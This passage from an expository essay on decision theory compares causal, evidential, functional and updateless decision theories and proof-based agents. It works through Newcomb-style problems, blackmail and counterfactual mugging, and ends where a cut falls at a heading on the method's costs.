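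A CDT agent refuses. If the probability of a scandal is *s*, its expected loss is $150 million × *s* if it refuses and $100 million more if it pays. An FDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. It reasons that its response affects whether the researcher sends the message but not whether there is a scandal, so it compares the two expected losses in the table.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about termites and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They also object that EDT agents will pay to avoid information. Here, an EDT agent that foresaw its own response would pay up to $99.6 million beforehand to have its messages blocked.

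EDT's defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that an EDT agent that chose its response before any message came would calculate the same values as in the table's final column, and would refuse. The loss therefore comes from combining evidential reasoning with updating on the message, and the agent would avoid it by choosing a policy in advance.

### Actions the agent does not expect to take

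EDT can also choose badly when an agent is certain of what it will do. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that it will take the $1. It cannot condition on taking the $100, because that has probability zero. The usual version of EDT leaves such actions out of the comparison, so the agent takes the $1, which makes its belief true.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that the obvious repair, leaving the agent slightly uncertain about its choice, can make things worse. Suppose a cosmic ray might hit the agent's circuits and reverse its choice, and that the agent would then need a $1,000 check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, then it takes the $100 almost only when it has been hit. Taking the $100 is therefore evidence of a hit, with an expected value of about $100 − $1,000 = −$900. So the agent takes the $1, and its beliefs are again accurate. CDT and FDT agents take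 the $100, because neither choice causes a hit or is logically connected to one.

The agent falls into this trap only if it starts with an extreme belief. If the chance of a hit is one in a million, the probability it assigns to taking the $100 by choice must be below about nine in a million. A designer could try to keep the agent less certain than that, but an agent that predicts itself well will often be nearly certain of what it is about to do, and a deterministic program that can read its own code may be completely certain.

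Neal gives an everyday example in which EDT follows an unhelpful correlation. A voter is both tolerant and conscientious and supports the liberal candidate. In this electorate, tolerant people lean liberal and conscientious people lean conservative. The voter believes their own decision to vote is evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about whether anyone else will. Voting is then bad news, because it suggests a high conservative turnout. EDT can therefore recommend staying at home even when voting takes almost no time or effort.

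### How far the tickle defence reaches

The main defence of EDT is the tickle defence, which says that an agent who already knows its own urges learns nothing more from acting on them. Ellery Eells developed the best-known version, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) states it in terms of probabilities. Let C be a hidden common cause, such as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, let A be the action it encourages, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

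1. The cause can influence the action only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. The agent knows its own beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1 and therefore P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).

The action then provides no evidence about the hidden cause or its other effects. EDT therefore has the same result as CDT, and the agent can smoke.

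The first step is the most doubtful. Neal points out that a common cause could instead affect which decision rule people follow. There would then be no urge to notice, and the agent would get the evidence only by deciding. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reports that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, endorses the tickle defence for the smoking case. But he denies that it carries over to two prisoners who share a way of deliberating, because neither can know what they will decide until they finish deliberating. Neal finds it odd to accept the defence in one case and not the other.

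Ahmed's point about prisoners seems right for programs. Two copies can know everything about their goals and beliefs but not know their common output until they compute it. EDT therefore still recommends cooperating with an exact copy. However, Khan notes that Eells's version leads the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a designer who builds it in loses most of EDT's advantage there.

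Eells also needed to explain how an agent comes to know itself so well. Huttegger, building on work by Brian Skyrms, replaces this assumption with gradual deliberation. The agent's probability of taking both boxes rises or falls in proportion to how much better or worse that option currently looks, and the agent revises its estimates as this probability changes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent always ends up taking both boxes, as CDT recommends. Khan shows that this agreement with CDT is harder to extend to problems where each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it, because the result can depend on how the deliberation proceeds. *metatickles and ratificationism* makes the related objection to Eells that, although removing misleading evidence guarantees the right choice when one action is better in every state of the world, some Newcomb-like problems have no such action.

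None of this helps with evidential blackmail, where even an EDT agent that knows itself perfectly still pays. Paying is connected to good news because of the sender's rule, not because of a hidden influence on the agent's desires.

### What CDT holds fixed

The best argument for CDT is dominance, the principle that an agent should choose one action over another if it is better in every possible state of the world. Neal recalls Nozick's version, in which a friend sits behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one. Whatever the friend sees, they will hope the participant takes both boxes. It seems perverse to ignore advice you know a well-informed friend would give.

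Yudkowsky and Soares reply that each theory defines dominance differently, because each holds different things fixed when considering a different action. CDT holds the prediction fixed. If the predictor is perfect, a CDT agent that takes both boxes and gets $1,000 will say that it would have got nothing by taking one, which means imagining that the perfect predictor would have been wrong this time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum is still 7336.

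They concede that FDT agents imagine impossible things too, since a fixed function can return only what it does return. So impossibility alone does not count against CDT. The dominance argument is very strong when nothing in the environment depends on the agent's reasoning, but much weaker when the environment contains a copy or an accurate model of the agent.

CDT's assumption can be costly in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death tells a man in Damascus to expect him tomorrow. Death always predicts correctly where the man will be and goes there. Surviving is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. EDT and FDT agents see that they will die either way, so they stay and save the $1,000. A CDT agent that expects to stay concludes that Death will be in Damascus and that Aleppo is safe, so it wants to flee. Once it expects to flee, it concludes that Death will be in Aleppo and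 wants to stay.

James Joyce, who defends CDT, proposes that the agent settle at the point where both options look equally good, here a 50.05% probability of staying. Each city then looks worth $499,500, although the agent knows it is certain to die. Suppose someone offers to sell it a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so an agent that used it to choose a city would have an even chance of surviving, worth $499,500 on average. But the CDT agent already values its position at $499,500, so it won't pay $1 for the coin.

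CDT also has a modelling problem that does not involve predictors. Its graph treats the action as a single node that can be set from outside, but a real program's action comes from many physical parts. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a machine that may overheat, where some choices take more computation than others. A graph that contains only the final choice leaves out the heat produced in reaching it. A better graph may be possible, but CDT does not include a method for constructing one.

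### When one-boxing pays

Neal recommends taking both boxes against a predictor that relies on statistical patterns and one box against a predictor that simulates the participant. Neal derives both answers from CDT and supports the first with a version of the problem in which the predictor makes no individual forecasts.

In this impersonal version, the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves everyone's empty otherwise. Suppose participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20% and consider these equally likely. A participant who sees themselves as typical and takes one box should be 80% confident that one-boxers are the majority, since 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Yet in any such population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more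 than one-boxers. Neal believes ordinary statistical prediction from traits such as education or religion is similar, because the participant's choice only reveals which group they belong to.

This is persuasive for one person among many who think independently, but less so for a designer whose program makes up most of the population, because the designer's choice determines what the majority does.

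If the predictor simulates the participant, Neal gives the participant an equal chance of being the original or the simulation. Taking one box costs $1,000 if they are the original, but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box if they are the simulation. Taking one box is therefore better in expectation, even by CDT's rule, by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This assumes that the simulation cares what the original receives, as Neal thinks a person's simulation would.

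Neal's argument treats the original and its simulations as separate choosers. If the predictor goes by the majority of three simulations, the best plan is to randomise, taking one box with probability 0.99983. The original then occasionally takes both boxes and collects the extra $1,000, while two of the simulations very rarely take both boxes at once. This plan gains eight cents on average over always taking one box.

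So unmodified CDT can recommend one-boxing, but only if the agent might be the simulation. A predictor could instead analyse a program's code and prove what it will return without running it. A CDT agent would then be sure it was the original, take both boxes and find the opaque one empty. FDT would still recommend one box, provided its graph correctly connected the proof to the agent's decision.

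### The missing theory of logical dependence

Nobody knows how to build that graph in general. Ideally, an FDT agent would take a sentence such as "my decision function returns *a*" and work out what else would be true if that sentence were true. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define this operation, so their formula takes the graph as an input. In their worked examples they draw it by hand, with an arrow from the decision function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem and none to the termites in XOR blackmail. These arrows are sensible, but they largely determine the answer.

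CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. An experimenter can move a barometer's needle and see whether the weather changes, but cannot make 6288 + 1048 equal 3159 to see what else would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a comparable method for inferring logical dependence perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they are not sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate one.

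Statistics alone cannot establish whether another player's move depends on the agent's decision function. Suppose the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma matches the agent's move 90% of the time. If the other player is a copy of the agent, with random noise reversing its output one time in ten, its move depends on the agent's decision function, and an FDT agent should cooperate. If the two players match because similar backgrounds gave them similar habits, the graph may contain no such link, in which case the agent should defect. Two language models trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and FDT does not yet specify where.

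Larger groups raise the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If everyone knows that all ten follow FDT, they all vote, because each treats the ten decisions as connected. If three of the ten only roughly follow FDT, it is unclear how connected the decisions still are.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty a technical problem, not a reason to give up the theory, because people already reason fairly well about impossible suppositions. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, mostly about how other agents' predictions would differ. These points give some reason to expect useful heuristics, but programmers cannot yet turn them into a method.

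Researchers have tried several ways to avoid the graph. One is to ask "what if I used a different decision function?" instead of "what if my function returned something else?" But the predictor models the function the agent actually uses, so the agent still has to imagine how the prediction would change if that function behaved differently. Another is to condition on the sentence "my function returns *a*", as EDT does with actions. That sentence is logically false for every action the agent will not take, so an agent that realises this is back to conditioning on something with probability zero. Proof-based agents replace the graph with proofs about what follows from each possible output.

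## Choosing a policy before updating on what is observed

An EDT agent pays when it receives an evidential blackmail message, but it would refuse if it chose its response before the message arrived. A designer therefore has to decide not only how an agent estimates consequences, but also whether it updates on its observations before choosing or chooses using its prior probabilities.

An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, for example by taking the long road after "wet". But its calculation still includes the cases that its observation rules out, whereas an updateful agent drops them.

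### Dai's procedure step by step

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the agent as a program S. It receives an input *x*, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The world is also a program, which calls S somewhere in its code or contains something that depends on what S returns. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it assigns a prior probability to each candidate. On receiving *x*, it does the following:

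1. It lists the outputs it could return.
2. For each output *a*, it supposes that S(*x*) = *a* and works out how every candidate world would then run. This includes worlds where S never receives *x* but a predictor calculates what S would do with it.
3. It averages the utilities of the results, weighted by the prior.
4. It returns the output with the highest average.

This is UDT 1.0. Dai later proposed UDT 1.1, which compares complete policies instead of single outputs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, state each version in one line. Here they are next to EDT, where "argmax" means the option that makes the quantity after it as large as possible:

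```
EDT:       a* = argmax over a   E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
UDT 1.0:   a* = argmax over a   E(V | S(x) = a)
UDT 1.1:   f* = argmax over f   E(V | S = f),  then return f*(x)
```

UDT 1.0 leaves out the condition OBS = *x*. The observation only tells the agent which of its outputs it is choosing.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the averages in full. Let H be one complete account of how all the candidate worlds might run, and U(H) its utility:

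```
UDT 1.0:   value of output a on input x  =  sum over H of  M(x, a, H) × U(H)
UDT 1.1:   value of policy f             =  sum over H of  M(f, H) × U(H)
```

M is the probability of H if the agent returns that output or follows that policy. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" but doesn't specify how to build it, which leaves a gap in UDT similar to the missing graph in FDT.

In ordinary problems, this procedure gives the same answers as updating. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn holding five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. Suppose the first ball is red. Under the prior, the sequence red-red has probability 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and red-white has probability 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18.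 Answering *q* after one red ball therefore contributes (2/9) log *q* + (5/18) log(1 − *q*) to the average score. This contribution is highest when *q* = 4/9, which is also the answer from Bayesian updating, because four of the nine remaining balls are red.

Sequences that begin with white do not affect this answer, because nothing in them depends on what the agent says after a red ball. Updating is a safe shortcut only when the cases are separate in this way.

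### Coordinating with oneself

Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

Demski and colleagues use this example to show how UDT 1.0 can fail. The inputs "first time" and "second time" differ, so the agent chooses its response to each separately. Suppose it assigns probability *g* to pressing green on the other occasion, whatever it does on this one. Green is worth 10*g* and red is worth 5(1 − *g*), so red is better if *g* is below one third. An agent with such a prior presses red both times and gets $5, and these choices make its low estimate of *g* correct.

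An agent using UDT 1.1 compares four policies. Pressing green both times is worth $10, pressing red both times is worth $5, and the two policies that press one of each are worth nothing. The agent presses green whatever it previously expected of itself, because a complete policy specifies which button it presses on both occasions.

UDT 1.0 would also press green if its estimate of *g* were higher, or if the two occasions looked identical, since it would then choose one output for both. Dai's original example is harder to fix this way. Two copies of an agent learn that they are number 1 and number 2. Each picks A or B, and each gets $10 only if they pick differently. If copy 1 assumes copy 2 will match it, both options are worth nothing. If it assumes copy 2 will do the opposite, both are worth $10. Either way, it may as well pick A. Copy 2 can reason the same way and also pick A.

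UDT 1.1 finds two equally good policies: copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B, or the reverse. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and carry out the same policy. Agents with different code or goals cannot rely on this.

The drawback of UDT 1.1 is the number of policies it has to search, which is about 10³⁰ with just two actions and 100 possible observations. Demski and colleagues think it is not feasible to build a powerful agent that chooses all its responses in one calculation. They find UDT 1.0 more promising, but their proofs that an agent using it would not choose to modify itself have to assume that there are no coordination failures like the one with the buttons.

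### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a case in which updating changes the answer. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, an honest and perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and if so gives it $100. Written as a program, the problem is:

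```
def mugging(S):
    if coin() == "heads":
        return -10 if S("heads") == "pay" else 0
    return 100 if predict(S, "heads") == "pay" else 0
```

Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After seeing heads, an updateful agent assigns tails a probability of zero. Paying would then certainly lose it $10, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. An updateless agent pays, because its output after heads also determines what the last line of the program returns. Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian concern for all of one's possible selves, in which the self that sees heads gives up $10 so that the self that sees tails can have $100.

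Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If it is right with probability *r* about both agents who pay and agents who refuse, paying is worth 50*r* − 5 on average and refusing is worth 50(1 − *r*), so paying is better when *r* is above 55%.

Nesov's version has higher stakes, a $100 payment against a $10,000 reward, and rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent learns about the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand. It will never meet the predictor again, so its reputation does not matter. Nesov also stipulates that if there are many parallel worlds, the coin landed the same way in almost all of them, so almost nobody receives the reward. He calculates that paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, but leaves readers to decide whether giving up $100 for a counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

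Many people's intuition is to refuse, but a symmetric version makes that harder to defend. Suppose the predictor asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $100 if it would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays ends up with $90 for certain, and one that always refuses ends up with nothing. A CDT agent that has seen heads reasons that the $100 depends on what it would have done after tails, which it cannot now affect, so it refuses. It refuses after tails for the same reason. (An EDT agent may pay if it treats its choice after one result as evidence of what it would have done after the other.)

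A commenter on Nesov's post raised the different objection that there could just as easily be a predictor that rewards people who would refuse. Suppose this second predictor gives them $100, and the prior gives the agent probability *p* of meeting it and 1 − *p* of meeting the mugger. Paying the mugger is then worth 45(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 100*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 31%. After meeting the mugger, an updateful agent could ignore the second predictor, which would then probably be much less likely than the mugger. An updateless agent must still weigh the two by their prior probabilities, and choosing a prior is a difficult problem of its own.

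### Counterfactual blackmail

The same reasoning can protect an agent from threats. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and a trading agent at least $150 million each. The researcher can release the virus in a dormant state and then demand $100 million to keep it from activating. The researcher has the agent's source code, predicts it perfectly, and is cautious enough to release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

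Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so CDT and EDT agents both pay. Paying prevents the harm here, unlike in evidential blackmail, so switching from evidential to causal reasoning does not help.

An updateless agent compares the policies of paying and refusing. The researcher releases the virus only when the agent would pay, so a policy of paying costs the agent $100 million and a policy of refusing costs it nothing. Suppose instead that the researcher is sometimes wrong, equally often about both kinds of agent, and that an agent that refuses after the virus is released loses $150 million. Refusing is still the better policy as long as the error rate is below 40%.

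Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent looking at a live virus has to act as if it cannot tell whether it is seeing the virus or is part of the researcher's forecast, because the forecast is about what the agent would do on seeing exactly this. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent that imagines refusing blackmail and concludes that, in that case, nobody would have blackmailed it. If the blackmailer predicts accurately, the agent is right, because it never receives a threat.

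### Transparent Newcomb

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. A rule such as "fill the large box if the agent will take only that box" is no longer clear, because the agent might choose differently depending on whether the box is full. Some agents would take both boxes if the large one were full and only the large one if it were empty, which would make either prediction false. Matt MacDermott and colleagues avoid this in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* by having the predictor fill the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box *upon seeing it full*.

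The predictor could instead consider what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty. The table gives the average winnings for each policy under each rule, if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever it sees | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | **$990,010** | $10,990 |
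| Both if full, one box if empty | $10,010 | **$990,990** |
| Both, whatever it sees | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Under the first rule, the agent should leave the $1,000 when the large box is full. If the predictor has made a mistake and the box is empty, the agent should take both, because its response to an empty box has no effect on the prediction. Under the second rule, the agent should take both when the box is full and leave the $1,000 when it is empty. Leaving the $1,000 then means getting nothing, but the predictor nearly always fills the box for an agent that would do this. An updateless agent therefore has to know which of its responses the predictor considers, rather than just learning to "take one box".

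CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, and average $11,000 under either rule. When they see that the large box is full, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one. EDT loses its advantage over CDT here, because the agent's choice provides no further evidence about a box it can already see into. As MacDermott and colleagues note, either agent would accept a chance to bind itself in advance to taking only the large box if that box is full. On the figures in the table, it would pay up to $979,010 for this.

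### Six combinations

An agent can be updateful or updateless regardless of how it estimates consequences. MacDermott and colleagues combine each option with evidential, causal and functional estimates, giving six procedures. Here, a decision rule is the agent's whole policy for a single choice, and "physical" and "logical" refer to the kind of graph the agent uses. Transparent Newcomb is the version in which the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and the agent does see a full box.

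| Procedure | How it values an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Copy Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT | Conditions on the observation and the action | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateful CDT | Conditions on the observation, sets the action in a physical graph | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Conditions on the observation, sets the action in a logical graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
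| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the decision rule in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless FDT | Sets the decision rule in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

What most people call EDT and CDT are the updateful versions, while FDT normally means the updateless one.

Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because, in these graphs, the prediction physically depends on the agent's decision rule, so setting the rule changes what is in the box. But this depends on when the agent chooses its rule. If the predictor based its forecast on something fixed before then, such as an old copy of the agent's code, a causal agent would see no way to affect the forecast and would take both boxes.

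Updateless CDT still defects against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither player observes anything before moving, so updating makes no difference. The players' rules have a common cause in their source code, but in a physical causal graph, setting one player's rule leaves the other's unchanged. The usual causal argument for defecting therefore still applies. To cooperate, the agent would have to change how it estimates consequences.

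To be updateless, an agent must choose among decision rules and also leave its observation out of the calculation. If it conditions on seeing a full box before comparing rules, "take both if full" still earns $1,000 more, so the agent won't act as it would have committed to act.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only probabilities, not a logical graph, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. The updateful versions disagree more clearly in evidential blackmail, where an updateful EDT agent pays and an updateful FDT agent refuses. Updateless EDT is therefore attractive to a designer, although it still has EDT's difficulty with options that have probability zero.

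Dai's theory is harder to classify. Its formula looks evidential because it conditions on an output. But MacDermott and colleagues prefer to treat the theory's intended notion of dependence as logical, since the theory seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion problem. They cannot settle the question because neither UDT nor FDT has a full formal definition.

### Earlier versions of the idea

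Philosophers had considered choosing whole plans before Dai did. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier, who argued for the idea in 1994. They also mention an infinite decision problem from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003).

In that problem, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one by one at ever shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. Each piece gives Eve utility equal to its size, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any single piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does with the others, so a CDT or EDT agent that treats the choices as independent accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If Eve could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get about 0.999.

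UDT 1.0 can fail here as it does with the buttons, because it considers one response at a time. UDT 1.1 would avoid the disaster, but it has no best policy to find, because stopping one piece later is always slightly better. It would need an extra rule that accepts a policy close enough to optimal.

Arntzenius and colleagues thought Eve was rational and lacked only a useful ability, binding herself to a plan. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) turns this defence into a general principle and rejects it. Under the principle, a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham compares this to an earlier attempt to excuse decision rules by appealing to mixed acts, in which an agent randomises between options, and thinks it fails for similar reasons.

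Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of "binding". It can mean having an extra option, such as a button that commits the agent to a plan, or having the willpower to follow a plan. Willpower does not help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because the agent cannot carry out a plan that the theory requires it to abandon. An updateless agent needs neither the button nor the willpower, because its decision rule already requires it to follow the plan. Soares and Fallenstein note that Meacham also proposed a procedure similar to Dai's.

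### The case for updating

The argument for updating is that an observation tells an agent which case it is in. After the coin lands heads, the agent knows there is no $100 to win, and it seems odd to act on a probability of one half that it knows is out of date. Schwarz argues similarly that the rational choice in transparent Newcomb is to take both boxes, because this guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million.

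In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes students who wanted to take one box in the transparent version because committing to do so would make the million likely. He replies that their argument is most convincing if they know in advance that they will face the problem. This is a good objection to confusing committing to an action with performing it. In Nesov's case, for example, the agent had no earlier opportunity to commit.

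But MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent does not need that opportunity. If it reliably acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting, an accurate predictor will foresee this, and the agent will do as well as if it had signed a contract. This shows which agents do better on average, but an agent that already knows its situation may not care about the average, as in Bomb.

Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that an agent that selects policies never has to do worse than an updateful agent, because it can always adopt the policy of responding as the updateful agent would. An updateful agent, however, cannot always imitate the best policy. The argument is correct if performance is measured by expected utility under the prior, a policy has the same payoff however the agent arrived at it, and the agent can adopt whichever policy is best. These conditions can fail.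 Schwarz describes a two-stage variant of Newcomb's problem in which people who face the choices one at a time do better than people who choose a plan, because they are given better options.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what the agent values. Dai defines utility over how all the candidate worlds run, so an agent that sees heads still cares about what would have happened after tails. Many people do not care about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and by their values paying the mugger achieves nothing. A designer can give a program either kind of goal. Before the toss, the designer would want the program to pay, since this is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, the same designer might wish that the program would keep the $10, and might even edit the code to make sure, but a predictor that foresaw the edit would pay nothing on tails.

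## Choosing by proof: how a proof-based agent works

Dai's procedure relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to work out what follows from each possible output. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) proposed using formal proofs instead. If an agent proves "A() = *a* implies U() = *u*", it knows what utility comes with action *a*. The proof starts from the code of the world and the agent, so nobody has to draw a graph of what depends on what.

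### The algorithm

The agent searches for proofs of this form up to a fixed length N, records the highest utility it has proved for each action, and takes the action with the best record:

```
def A():
    proved = {}                               # best proved utility per action
    for text in all_texts(max_length = N):
        if text is a valid proof of "A() = a implies U() = u":
            proved[a] = max(u, proved.get(a, u))
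    if proved is empty:
        return DEFAULT
    return the action a with the highest proved[a]
```

A() needs a description of its own code, which a program can contain using a standard technique called quining. A() never runs U(), because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and the program would never stop. Instead, A() checks a finite list of texts for valid proofs, a process that always ends.

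In the program for Newcomb's problem, U() first sets `opaque`, the contents of the opaque box, to 1,000,000 if A() returns "one" and to 0 otherwise. It then returns `opaque`, plus 1,000 if A() returns "two". Each proof starts from one assumed output of A() and derives the value that U() returns.

| Step in U() | Assuming A() = "one" | Assuming A() = "two" |
|---|---|---|
| Value of `opaque` | 1,000,000 | 0 |
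| Test `A() == "one"` | True | False |
| Value returned | 1,000,000 | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 |

If N is large enough, the search finds both proofs, and A() returns "one". When U() runs, both calls to A() return "one", so the box is full and U() returns 1,000,000.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, U() calls A() once for each player and returns the first player's payoff. If A() returns "cooperate", it does so in both calls, and the payoff is 2. If A() returns "defect", the payoff is 1. The agent proves both statements and cooperates. It finds no proof that defecting gives a payoff of 3, because that payoff would require A() to return "cooperate" in one call and "defect" in the other.

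Soares and Fallenstein run the same game with a version that starts from the best outcome. It looks for a proof that cooperating gives 3, then that defecting gives 3, then that cooperating gives 2. The third search succeeds, so the agent cooperates. (Their version asks whether a proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can always determine, so they offer it as a definition of the best choice and not as practical code.)

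### What the proofs guarantee

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose the system is sound, the agent returns *a*, and its record for *a* is *u*. The agent has then proved "A() = *a* implies U() = *u*". Since this implication is true and the agent returns *a*, U() returns *u*. The agent therefore receives exactly the utility it proved for *a*, which is also the highest it proved for any action.

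This works even though most of the implications the agent proves have false premises. If A() returns "one", then "A() = two implies U() = five billion" is true and has a proof of some length. If the agent found that proof in its search, it would return "two" and, by the guarantee, receive five billion. But U() never returns five billion, so any proof of this statement must be longer than N.

For the same reason, the agent cannot find a proof much shorter than N that it will not return "two". A few more lines would turn such a proof into a proof of the five billion. One can still prove what A() returns by writing out its whole run, but the run checks every text up to length N, so that proof is too long for the agent to find.

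The agent cannot conclude that it will return "one" just from having proved a utility of 1,000,000 for that action and 1,000 for "two". As commenters on Slepnev's post explained, this conclusion assumes that the agent will not also find a proof of a still higher utility for "two". To rule that out, the agent would have to know that its formal system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. But a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An observer who reasons in a stronger system can prove what the agent will do.

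### Actions the agent does not take

The guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. Suppose the agent has proved a utility of 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so it takes action 2 and gets 1,000. This does not show that action 1 would have led to 5, because "A() = 1 implies U() = 5" is true whenever the agent does not take action 1.

A mistake about an untaken action matters only if the recorded utility is too low. Suppose action 1 would yield 10 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent proves that action 1 yields 0 and never finds the proof of 10. It then takes action 2. Its statement about action 1 remains true because it never takes that action, and the proof of 0 is called a spurious proof. The algorithm above is partly protected because it keeps the highest utility it finds for each action, so it corrects the 0 if the proof of 10 is also shorter than N. An agent that stops at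 the first proof for each action needs another safeguard, such as the chicken rule, under which it immediately takes any action that it proves it will not take.

A commenter showed that accurate beliefs do not solve this problem. Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent is given a probability of 99% for both "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and "action 2 implies a utility of 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements are true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1. Scoring the probabilities for accuracy would therefore not reveal the fault. The proof-based agent does better here because "action 1 implies a utility of 1,000" has a short proof. Slepnev replied that the difference between truth and provability seemed to be "the heart of decision theory".

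### Finding copies without being told where they are

When every call to A() is visible, as in the Newcomb program, you could replace them all with "one", then with "two", and compare the results. Slepnev conceded that proof search adds little in such cases. It becomes useful when part of the world computes the same output as A() using different code.

Nesov gives an example in *Controlling Constant Programs*. The predictor is now a separate program, P(), so the first line of U() becomes:

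```
opaque = 1000000 if P() == "one" else 0
```

If P() is A() rewritten with other variable names, replacing the visible call to A() changes the choice but not the prediction, and taking both boxes looks better by 1,000. The proof-based agent can instead prove that P() and A() return the same output and use that fact in its other proofs. What it does depends on what it can prove about P():

| What the agent can prove | Utility of "one" | Utility of "two" | Action |
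|---|---|---|---|
| P() = A() | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One box |
| P() = "one", whatever A() returns | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| P() = "two", whatever A() returns | 0 | 1,000 | Both boxes |
| Nothing about P() | No proof | No proof | Default |

The proof-based agent takes one box when it can prove that the prediction matches its choice, and both boxes when it can prove that the prediction is fixed. An FDT agent would make the same choices if someone gave it a graph with the correct arrows, whereas the proof-based agent works out the dependence from the code.

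Nesov warns that a problem's wording can hide this dependence. If a programmer supplies the world as a function of the agent's action, with the prediction P() computed inside it, it is easy to vary the action while holding the prediction fixed. Nesov recommends inserting A() into the function and then working out all the dependencies again.

In the discussion of *A model of UDT without proof limits*, a reader proposed doing the opposite and rewriting every U() as a function of the agent. The reply was that this can be done in many ways. One rewrite might ignore its input and repeat the original code, while another might include one copy of the agent but miss a slightly altered one, so the agent defects against its equal.

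Rewriting is easier if the problem already takes the agent as an input and gives the same payoff to any two agents that act alike. Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that one could then evaluate each policy by substituting it for the agent. Benson-Tilsen still studies proofs about the agent itself, to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction.

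This is an advantage over a hand-drawn graph, but only for connections that the agent can prove. A predictor that uses a rough model of the agent may be right 90% of the time without any proof linking its forecast to A(). In that case, a proof-based agent is no better off than an FDT agent without a graph.

### What the method costs

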